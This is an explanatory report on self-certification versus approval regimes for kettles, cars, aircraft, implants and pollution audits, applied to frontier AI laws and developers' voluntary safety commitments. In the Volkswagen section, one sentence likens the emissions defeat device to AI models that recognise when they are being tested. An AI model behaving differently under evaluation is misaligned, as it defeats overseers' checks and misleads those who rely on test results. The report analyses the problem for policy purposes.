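# Statutory and self-certified safety regimes for general-purpose AI models

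## What does it mean for a manufacturer to certify its own product?

Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its own product meets the legal safety requirements, and is liable if it does not. No official examines the product before it goes on sale. Most household electrical appliances in Europe and every new car in the United States are sold this way. Once a product is on sale, public authorities test samples, follow up complaints and can order it off the market. The main alternative is an approval regime, in which nobody may sell the product until a public authority, or a body acting for it, has approved it. Both Europe and the United States require such approval for airliners and medicines.

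Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws on the most capable AI models. The laws differ considerably, but together they require developers to assess risks, report incidents and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks are written policies on what risks a developer tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Developers still do much of the checking themselves, so this looks a lot like self-certification. How far the experience with kettles and cars applies to AI depends on why self-certification works for those products.

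A general-purpose AI model is a model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets the weights, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Legislators use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and usually use it to define frontier models, the most capable ones. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the European definition of a provider: whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it on the market or into service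 under its own name or trademark. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a system in its work, such as a bank that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions.

### Whether a duty is voluntary, and who checks it

A safety duty is voluntary if the law does not impose it, and compliance is self-certified if the company itself checks that it has met the duty. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but there are both legal and voluntary duties for which the company, an outside body or the state does the checking.

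| Who checks | Voluntary | Statutory |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Industry-wide agreements among US carmakers on safety features | Electric kettles in the EU |
| An outside body | The UL mark on a household appliance in the US | Gas boilers in the EU |
| The state | Five-star crash ratings for US cars | New aircraft designs in the US |

Two of the voluntary examples come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's history of the agency, describes how it brokers industry-wide agreements that nobody can enforce in court. NHTSA also runs crash tests itself and publishes star ratings for car buyers, but carmakers have no legal duty to earn five stars. UL, originally Underwriters' Laboratories, is a private testing organisation. According to the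 Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Six steps to CE marking for goods sold within the EU*, the UL mark may appear only on products that UL itself has found to meet the applicable standard. No general federal law requires kettles sold in the United States to carry the mark, though many retailers do.

Debates about regulation tend to overlook the top right-hand cell, where the law imposes a duty and the manufacturer certifies its own compliance. A European kettle maker, for example, has a statutory duty and faces recalls and penalties if it breaches that duty, but it still checks its own work. Calling this "self-regulation" understates the role of the law, though a statutory duty doesn't guarantee that anyone except the maker has examined the product. The same is true of an AI law that requires a developer to write a safety framework but lets the developer judge whether it has followed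 that framework.

### An electric kettle in Europe

A 230-volt kettle sold in the EU falls under the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Low Voltage Directive, which covers most electrical equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. Equipment may go on sale only if it does not endanger people, domestic animals or property when its owner installs, maintains and uses it properly. An annex expands this rule into a list of safety objectives, which product lawyers call essential requirements. People and domestic animals must have adequate protection against injury from direct or indirect contact. The equipment must not produce dangerous temperatures, arcs or radiation. Its insulation must suit foreseeable conditions, and a foreseeable overload must not put anyone in danger. The list takes up about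 a page and contains no numerical limits.

The numerical limits are in the harmonised standard, an EU-recognised document that turns a broad legal requirement into specific technical tests and limits. Three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write these standards. The one for kettles is EN 60335-2-15, the European version of a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The 2024 international edition covers kettles of up to ten litres, along with egg boilers, rice cookers and feeding-bottle heaters (IEC, 2024). CENELEC's *EN 60335-2-15:2016* (2016), since replaced, has clauses on access to live parts, heating, and leakage current and electric strength at operating temperature. An earlier international edition (IEC, 2012) also has tests of stability, mechanical strength and overload protection. A technician can run these tests on a bench and record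 a pass or a fail.

Companies don't have to follow the harmonised standard, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat a kettle that meets the standard as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guidance page for businesses, explains that a manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but must then document in more detail how the product satisfies the legal requirements. The presumption applies only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, and only to the safety objectives that the standard covers. Where no harmonised standard exists, the Low Voltage Directive relies on international standards or, if there are none, on the national standards of the country of manufacture.

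The manufacturer then goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. For kettles this is "internal production control", also called Module A, and an annex to the European Union directive sets out the steps. The company analyses the risks and tests the kettle. It may pay a laboratory to do the testing, but it remains responsible. It assembles a technical file with drawings, circuit diagrams, design calculations, test reports and a list of the standards it has applied, and organises production so that each kettle matches the file. Someone at the company signs a declaration of conformity, a form with seven short items, including a statement that the manufacturer issues it under its "sole responsibility". The company then fixes the CE mark to the kettle and may place it on the market, which means making it available for the first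 time.

The company sends nothing to a regulator during this process. It keeps the file and the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for them. No organisation owns the CE mark or authorises its use, as the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service notes, although many shoppers assume that it works like the UL mark.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Where the risk warrants it, the company must test samples of kettles already on the market, investigate complaints and keep a register of them. If it has reason to believe that a kettle does not comply, it must immediately correct the fault, withdraw the kettle from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. If there is a danger, it must also tell the national authorities. Importers must check that the manufacturer carried out the assessment and drew up the file, and shops must check for the mark and the accompanying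 documents. Each kettle, or its packaging, carries a type, batch or serial number so that investigators can trace a faulty kettle to its production run.

The state's role is market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale and can order corrections, withdrawals and recalls. Such checks are rare. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024. With a population of roughly 450 million, that is about 46,000 products of all kinds, from toys to power tools. The European Commission calls this level of surveillance insufficient.

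### When an outside body has to check

When EU lawmakers write the law for a class of products, they select from the assessment procedures in the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). They chose self-certification for kettles, so the kettle maker does not make that choice. The decision has eight basic modules, lettered A to H. Jacobs and colleagues describe how these vary in the work they leave to the manufacturer and in the involvement of an outside body or an accredited in-house one.

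The European Commission tells manufacturers that they cannot check the safety of higher-risk products alone. A notified body must check it before the CE mark goes on. *CE Marking*, an online repost of an older version of the Commission's guidance, gives gas boilers as the example. A notified body is an organisation, typically private, that a national government has designated to assess certain kinds of product. The manufacturer picks one from a public database and pays for its work. In most cases the body examines the product's design and the manufacturer's quality management. Alternatively, it examines a specimen of the product, called the "type", and then verifies that the finished products match it. The body issues a certificate, and the body's identification number appears with the CE mark. The manufacturer still signs the declaration and takes sole responsibility.

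The boiler cannot lawfully go on sale without the certificate, so this is in effect an approval regime run through a body that the applicant has picked. Jacobs and colleagues, who all work for Germany's national accreditation body, report that scholars object to handing assessments to private firms that have contracts with the companies they assess. To counterbalance this, each member state has one public accreditation authority, which assesses and monitors the assessors.

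Whether a notified body must assess a product can also depend on whether there are agreed standards to assess it against. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems for particular sensitive uses, separately from general-purpose models. For biometric systems in this category, Jacobs and colleagues explain, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when the standards organisations fail to produce standards. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. Lawmakers evidently trusted a provider to assess itself only when it had an agreed text to measure itself against. But they did not apply this idea consistently, because providers of high-risk systems for education or employment assess themselves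 whether or not a standard exists.

### Cars in the United States

American car law has no notified bodies. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* caused a public outcry, and left certification entirely to manufacturers. Lee Vinsel, who has written a history of car regulation, found no record of any public leader at the time raising the possibility of approval before sale, according to The Verge's 2022 article *There’s no driving test for self-driving cars in the US*.

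The government writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which range from the strength of door hinges to the speed of windscreen wipers. According to the legal summary site PolicyRisk, the statute requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. These are performance standards, which specify how the car must behave in a given test and leave the engineering to the company.

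The U.S. Code's *49 USC 30115* requires a carmaker to certify to the dealer at delivery that each vehicle complies with the applicable standards, and to show this on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle. A person may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect, so a carmaker cannot protect itself by choosing not to check.

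A manufacturer has a lot of freedom in how it checks that its product meets the federal standards. SEMA, a trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, advises its members that a certification needs some reasonable basis, but that engineering analysis or computer simulation can provide it without a crash test. The test procedures in the standards apply to the government's own tests. NHTSA restated this position in a notice that withdrew contrary statements, including some in a 2016 letter to Google, and added that manufacturers need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run its tests on it. So a company may lawfully certify a car of novel design that NHTSA has no procedure for testing.

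NHTSA does not certify vehicles or issue approval stickers. Since 1968 it has run a compliance testing programme, buying new vehicles from dealers and testing them against the standards. Because the maker does not know which car the agency will buy, it cannot prepare a special one. The Verge reported that the agency opened only 90 investigations into breaches of the standards in 2020.

A recall follows from either non-compliance with a federal standard or a safety-related defect, which may have nothing to do with any standard. In either case the manufacturer must notify NHTSA, then tell owners and dealers and provide a remedy. NHTSA's handbook for manufacturers covers these duties in two chapters. Mashaw and Harfst show that the agency's power over defects gradually became the centre of the system. Early on, NHTSA wrote standards to force the industry to adopt new safety technology. It lost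 badly in court, while judges were receptive to recalls, and by the mid-1980s it had largely given up writing rules in favour of recalling cars. In the years before Mashaw and Harfst wrote in 2017, it was recalling more vehicles than Americans bought new.

Manufacturers certify only to existing standards, but the agency's defect power also covers hazards that no standard addresses. In 2022, according to The Verge, no federal standard addressed driver-assistance software. A company could therefore put such software on the road without certifying it, and the agency could step in only after seeing a pattern of dangerous problems.

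### Type approval

In Europe, the same carmaker must obtain type approval from an EU member state before selling a new model or component. The state's officials review data and carry out inspections and tests. Approval covers the type, so each car built to it can be sold without being examined individually. Software updates also need approval in advance, which they don't in the United States. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has described new things as "legal by default" in the United States and "illegal by default" in Europe. In 2019 the European rules obliged Tesla to limit how sharply its Autopilot driver-assistance system could turn the steering wheel.

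That is roughly true of cars, but not of products in general. The EU requires approval for cars but lets kettle makers certify their own products. The United States lets carmakers certify their own vehicles but requires Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval for a new aircraft or an altered component. Cost is one reason legislatures do not require approval for everything. According to a 2014 federal workforce assessment cited by The Verge, more than 6,000 people at the FAA worked on vehicle safety, compared with 90 at NHTSA. Finch Fulton, a former transport official in the first Trump administration, told The Verge that type approval for cars would bring no clear benefits and an "astronomical" rise in NHTSA's budget. Kelly Funkhouser of Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, took the opposite view, arguing that government moves too slowly for self-certification to work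 because standards arrive long after the technology.

### Four conditions

Neither the Low Voltage Directive nor the American statute lists the reasons to trust a manufacturer's signature. Comparing the two systems suggests that they rest on four conditions. The list is an inference from how the systems work, and it draws on only two cases, both involving mass-produced hardware.

*A testable standard.* A declaration of conformity is informative only if people can agree on what would make it false. The kettle's declaration can be checked by measuring leakage current, and the car's can be checked because car standards must be stated in objective terms. Testable standards take a long time to write. In the EU they take six years on average, and the Commission expects reforms it proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to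 improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Verge quotes a trial lawyers' association's estimate that a new element in the American car standards takes ten to fifteen years. European law does allow a manufacturer to certify directly against the safety objectives, without a standard, but the manufacturer must then construct the tests and the argument itself, and an authority that doubts the result has a harder case to make.

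Self-certification assumes that a product stays as certified. A manufacturer can reasonably test a few kettles and sign for all of them because the others are copies and because a kettle is still essentially the same appliance in its third year. Ashton observes that EU product law as a whole concentrates on the moment when a product is first placed on the market. Similarly, the American certificate covers the car at delivery. Both systems have ways of dealing with change. Under the Low Voltage Directive, for instance, an importer or distributor who modifies equipment in a way that may affect its compliance takes on all the duties of a manufacturer. But both systems treat change as the exception, which already fits poorly with cars that receive new software every few weeks.

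Under self-certification, the state checks products after they are sold rather than before, so it relies on someone noticing failures. This works well for kettles. A faulty one gives somebody a shock or starts a fire, and it can be identified afterwards by its batch number. Buyers, hospitals and insurers detect most failures free of charge, which allows authorities to manage despite testing so few products. The method works less well when the harm is slow, or when nobody can tell which product caused it.

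An honest manufacturer may need no threat of a penalty, but self-certification also has to work for dishonest ones. In the usual economic reasoning about deterrence, *S* is what a company saves by cutting corners, *p* is the probability that someone finds out, and *L* is what the company then loses in recall costs, fines, damages and future sales. Cheating is profitable, on average, whenever *S* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose that thinner insulation saves €200,000 over the life of a kettle model, and that one bad model in twenty is discovered. The loss must then exceed €4 million to make cheating unprofitable. A well-known brand could easily lose that much, but for a seller with no assets in Europe, *L* is close to zero whatever the statute provides. The Commission has been drafting a law that would make online marketplaces liable for non-compliant imports, according to Euronews' *EU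 Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), which would at least place the loss on a company that regulators can reach.

In the same arithmetic, detection and penalties can substitute for each other, since a high penalty (*L*) makes up for a low chance of detection (*p*). American regulators can tolerate standards that take a decade partly because their recall power covers defects that no standard mentions. One gas boiler failure can kill a household, so European lawmakers require a notified body to check boilers before they are sold. A missing standard is harder to make up for, because outside inspectors and manufacturers both need something to test against. When EU rules do not yet cover a feature of a car, European regulators require the carmaker to show that the car is at least as safe with the feature as without it.

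## How well have self-certification and outside checks worked for other products?

If self-certification depends on a testable standard, a product that doesn't change after certification, failures that someone notices, and penalties that exceed the savings from cheating, it should go wrong where any of these is missing. Most of the evidence comes from failures, because products that work don't prompt inquiries, so we can learn more from it about how certification breaks down than about how often.

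### Products on sale in Europe

Every year, market surveillance authorities from across Europe jointly buy products and send them to accredited laboratories. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* covers 656 samples from seven product groups. Of 81 baby soothers, 20 (25%) failed at least one laboratory test, as did 24 of 60 high chairs (40%) and 42 of 87 strings of decorative lights (48%). Of these products, the lights are the most similar to the kettle, since they plug into the mains and fall under the same Low Voltage Directive. Most of the lights that failed had faulty wiring.

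A product can break the rules without being dangerous. The failure rate for high chairs doubled to 83% when the authorities also counted missing warnings, markings and instructions. They judged that nine of the 87 strings of lights posed a serious risk.

Other campaigns have had worse results. In spring 2025, officials checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices sold online from outside the EU, and more than half broke EU product rules, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). Laboratories then tested a selection of these products and found that 84% of those tested were dangerous. In June, the European Commission (2026) published tests of radio-controlled toys and similar devices in which 81% of the samples failed.

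These percentages overstate how bad European products are in general, because inspectors target products they suspect are bad. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 products on sale are unsafe, and inspectors test 60 that look suspicious and find that 30 are unsafe. They will report a failure rate of 50%, although the true rate is 5%. The European Commission acknowledges that authorities typically choose samples by risk and that the results are not "a statistically robust representation of the European Single Market". Estimating the general rate would require a random sample, but an authority with a small budget has little reason to test products that are probably fine.

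Comparisons within a campaign are more informative. The Austrian consumer-health office BAVG reported that only 15 of 89 swings, climbing frames and other activity toys met the requirements in a recent EU test. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* reports that 10 of the 27 toys from physical shops passed (37%), which leaves 5 passes among the 62 bought online (8%). Inspectors presumably looked for suspect toys in both places, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in compliance between shops and websites. The gap was much smaller in a similar campaign in 2020, when 26 of 43 toys bought in shops passed (60%) and 9 of 18 bought online did (50%).

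Two of the four conditions clearly held for these products. The laboratories had standards to test against, and a high chair doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Detection was weak and is getting weaker at the border. Ashton reports that customs checked 203 products per million imports in 2022 and only 82 per million in 2024, as the number of parcels rose sharply. Penalties were weak too. The authorities in the 2024 joint tests took 387 corrective measures, mostly recalls, sales bans and orders to change the product or its labels. Only 28 were sanctions against a company, and 16 of those concerned disposable e-cigarettes. A seller who loses only the remaining stock has little reason to test its products first. Kroet (2026) reports in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* that a draft of the EU's planned product reform would charge a fee on imported products and give customs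 new digital tools for spotting illegal ones.

### Children's products in the United States

In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, including Thomas & Friends trains, because of lead in the paint. Federal rules had limited lead in paint since the 1970s, and any competent laboratory could measure it. Detection failed because lead harms a child's brain slowly, and a parent who notices the effects years later will not trace them to a toy train.

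Congress responded with the *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. Section 102 requires third-party testing of children's products. The importer or domestic manufacturer still issues the certificate of compliance, but must base it on tests by an accredited laboratory, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third-Party Testing and Certification of Children's Products Continued Without Change*. The company chooses and pays the laboratory, and can even use its own if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, accepts that the laboratory is protected from management pressure.

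Toy recalls then fell by 86%, from 107 in 2007 to 15 in 2017, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2018), an advocacy group. Five years after the law passed, a leader of the CPSC claimed in HuffPost that toy recalls for lead had dropped by 80%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from third-party testing. The same law tightened the limits on lead, made a voluntary toy standard mandatory and raised penalties, while the CPSC put more inspectors at ports. The comparison also starts from 2007, the year of the scandal, when companies and officials were searching hard for lead, so recalls could have fallen because fewer toys were dangerous or because fewer people were looking. The testing requirement took effect on different dates for different products, so a researcher could compare products already covered with those not yet covered. No such comparison seems to exist, so the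 American experience is encouraging but weak evidence for outside testing.

The laboratories also need supervision. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the CPSC set up a process for using data on violations to assess the risks of the laboratories it accepts. Without one, a laboratory can go on testing even if toys it passes keep failing later at the port.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, which must approve new airliners, has never had enough engineers to examine every part itself, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company made findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. The 737 MAX therefore legally went through an approval regime, although in practice Boeing certified much of the plane itself.

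The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Early versions worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

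Boeing's engineers wrote the safety assessment of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, and the FAA eventually let the Boeing unit that acted on its behalf approve it too. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the assessment sent to the FAA still said MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, and that agency engineers learned of the larger figure only after the first crash. An international panel of aviation regulators found that year that the documents Boeing had submitted did not directly show the agency how MCAS worked.

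The assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The company had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

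In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

The penalty condition was met, since Boeing lost much more than it saved. It paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of defrauding the FAA, and the grounding of the fleet cost it far more. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, probably because the people making each decision did not expect a crash, and a penalty deters a company only from risks it recognises. The standard was only partly testable, because rating the severity of an MCAS failure meant guessing how pilots would react. The design also changed after the assessment on which the FAA relied, so the aircraft no longer matched that assessment by the time it entered service. Failures were noticeable, but only after people had died.

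Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of software that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It also individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected, though managers could still retaliate against its members.

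### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American carmakers certify their own compliance with crash-safety standards, but the Environmental Protection Agency certifies compliance with exhaust limits before sale, based largely on the manufacturer's own test results. Europe included exhaust emissions in type approval, and Volkswagen deceived regulators under both systems for years.

In the official test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signals such as speed, duration and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

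The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, exposed this while trying to show that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits in everyday driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them around California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. In their 2014 report, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in the California air regulator's laboratory.

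Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold certificates for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat emissions tests, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

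The standard set a precise limit in grams per mile, but the manufacturer knew exactly what the test looked like and could build a product that behaved differently during it. AI models that recognise when someone is testing them raise the same problem. Detection also failed, because drivers can't smell excess nitrogen oxides and patients can't trace their asthma to a particular car. The European Commission's own research centre had measured high on-road emissions from diesel cars by 2011, yet regulators did not pursue the discrepancy as possible cheating. In the deterrence arithmetic, *L* was enormous, but Volkswagen's engineers seem to have thought, correctly for several years, that *p* was close to zero.

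From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass an additional emissions test on public roads, using portable equipment. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this test. A car's software can still detect the equipment in principle, but ordinary traffic has much less of a pattern for it to recognise.

### PIP breast implants

Breast implants, like gas boilers, need a certificate from a notified body before they can carry the CE mark. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got its certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing organisation. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants.

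TÜV Rheinland had assessed the design and the quality system, which were acceptable as documented. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of industrial silicone before the inspectors came. Comparing purchase records with production figures would have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel for the implants it sold. The fraud ended in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures and the French medical-devices authority sent its own inspectors. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

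A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a company's business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. Missing the fraud therefore did not necessarily mean that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties.

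PIP's implants changed after certification, but the notified body relied on them staying the same. Harm to users was slow to reveal the problem, because implants may take years to rupture and even properly made ones sometimes do. The company was also too small to pay for the damage and went into liquidation in 2010, so the prospect of compensation claims did little to deter it. An outside certificate adds little if the manufacturer controls what the certifier sees. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

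### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The PIP case does not settle whether an assessor that depends on its client for income will inspect less thoroughly. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files a false report can lose its licence.

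Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories. They divided the factories at random. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
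- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than proper measurements would have cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

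To see whether auditors reported honestly under the ordinary system, the researchers also had the colleges make unannounced visits to factories in the comparison group. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, with 73% of readings in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that band and 59% above the limit. Many auditors had evidently written down a number that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

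Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, as shown by the suspiciously large number of readings just under the limit.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

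The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The other changes probably depend on each other. A factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the work, and auditors chosen by factories still compete for clients by being lenient, even with rechecks.

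Gujarat had a testable standard and a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. The system failed at detection because factories hired their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors or countries, and measuring smoke is easier for an auditor than judging a complicated design. Still, Gujarat's rules on auditor rotation and licensing resemble the safeguards that legislators usually choose, and those rules had done little on their own.

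According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and academic rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment.

### The case for self-certification

Defenders of self-certification can fairly reply that most of these failures happened under approval or outside assessment. Boeing, Volkswagen and PIP all held certificates issued by others. An approval requirement would also do little about the worst products in Europe's online market, whose sellers already ignore the law, and would mainly burden companies that comply. Ashton cites 5.8 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2025, and no authority could examine even each type of product in them in advance.

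Outside testing also has fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear because they have fewer units to spread them over. American craft toymakers complained about the 2008 law, and Congress responded in 2011 by easing its testing rules for small batches.

The innovation argument for self-certification is strongest for products that have no standards yet. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that slow type approval has held back self-driving cars in many countries, while the more flexible American system has attracted early development and investment. Owens once led the car regulator NHTSA and now works for Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, so he knows the system well and has a stake in it. He notes that test mileage in California more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, to about nine million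 miles a year.

California is an awkward example, though, because it requires permits. By Owens' own count, 30 companies could test there with a human in the vehicle in June 2025, but only six could test without one and only three could operate commercially. American companies also had more capital and software engineers than most foreign rivals. China has large robotaxi fleets even though operators there need government permission. Not needing federal approval probably helped American companies, but the comparison does not show how much.

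It is also hard to establish whether this flexibility makes Americans less safe. Road deaths per head are more than twice as high in the United States as in the EU, but Americans drive further, and Owens points out that at least 45% of their road deaths in 2020 involved speeding, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt. A fairer test would compare the cars themselves, as Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan and a Swedish research centre did in a 2015 study that carmakers had commissioned. Cars built to European rules protected their occupants better in frontal and side collisions, while cars built to American rules did better when they rolled over. Because the study used records of real crashes, its results reflect both the standards and how well carmakers comply with them, so they cannot separate the effect of type approval from that of the standards.

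Taken alone, the American evidence gives little support to checks made after sale. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall vehicle safety, and that much of the fall in death rates since the 1960s would have happened without the regulator's technology rules. They do not conclude that safety should be left to manufacturers, because they think waiting for the industry to introduce airbags on its own timetable may have led to more deaths.

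Owens himself wants the government to do more in one respect. He proposes that federal regulators develop a set of traffic situations that a self-driving car must handle, and then performance requirements. Developers can test a few hundred vehicles without such rules, but he argues that they will hesitate to build factories for mass production until they know what the rules will require.

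## What have AI developers' voluntary commitments achieved?

AI developers made safety promises to governments before any law required them to. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. Their promises included having people inside and outside the company test models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and publishing what their models could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made stronger commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point,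 but neither this agreement nor the White House one carried a penalty for breaking it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments against a detailed rubric for each commitment, giving points only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Companies have decent reasons not to describe their security to potential thieves, but outsiders cannot rely on commitments they have no way to check.

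The Seoul promise got companies to write frameworks. Three developers had one before the summit, and twelve did by late 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than what the companies had agreed to, so the scores do not show what share of its promises each company kept. But the researchers also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was an important part of what they had promised in Seoul.

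### A government review that developers may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

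The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, so officials would see the model at an earlier stage. The order is also narrow, because a model's designation depends only on its cyber capabilities and not on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

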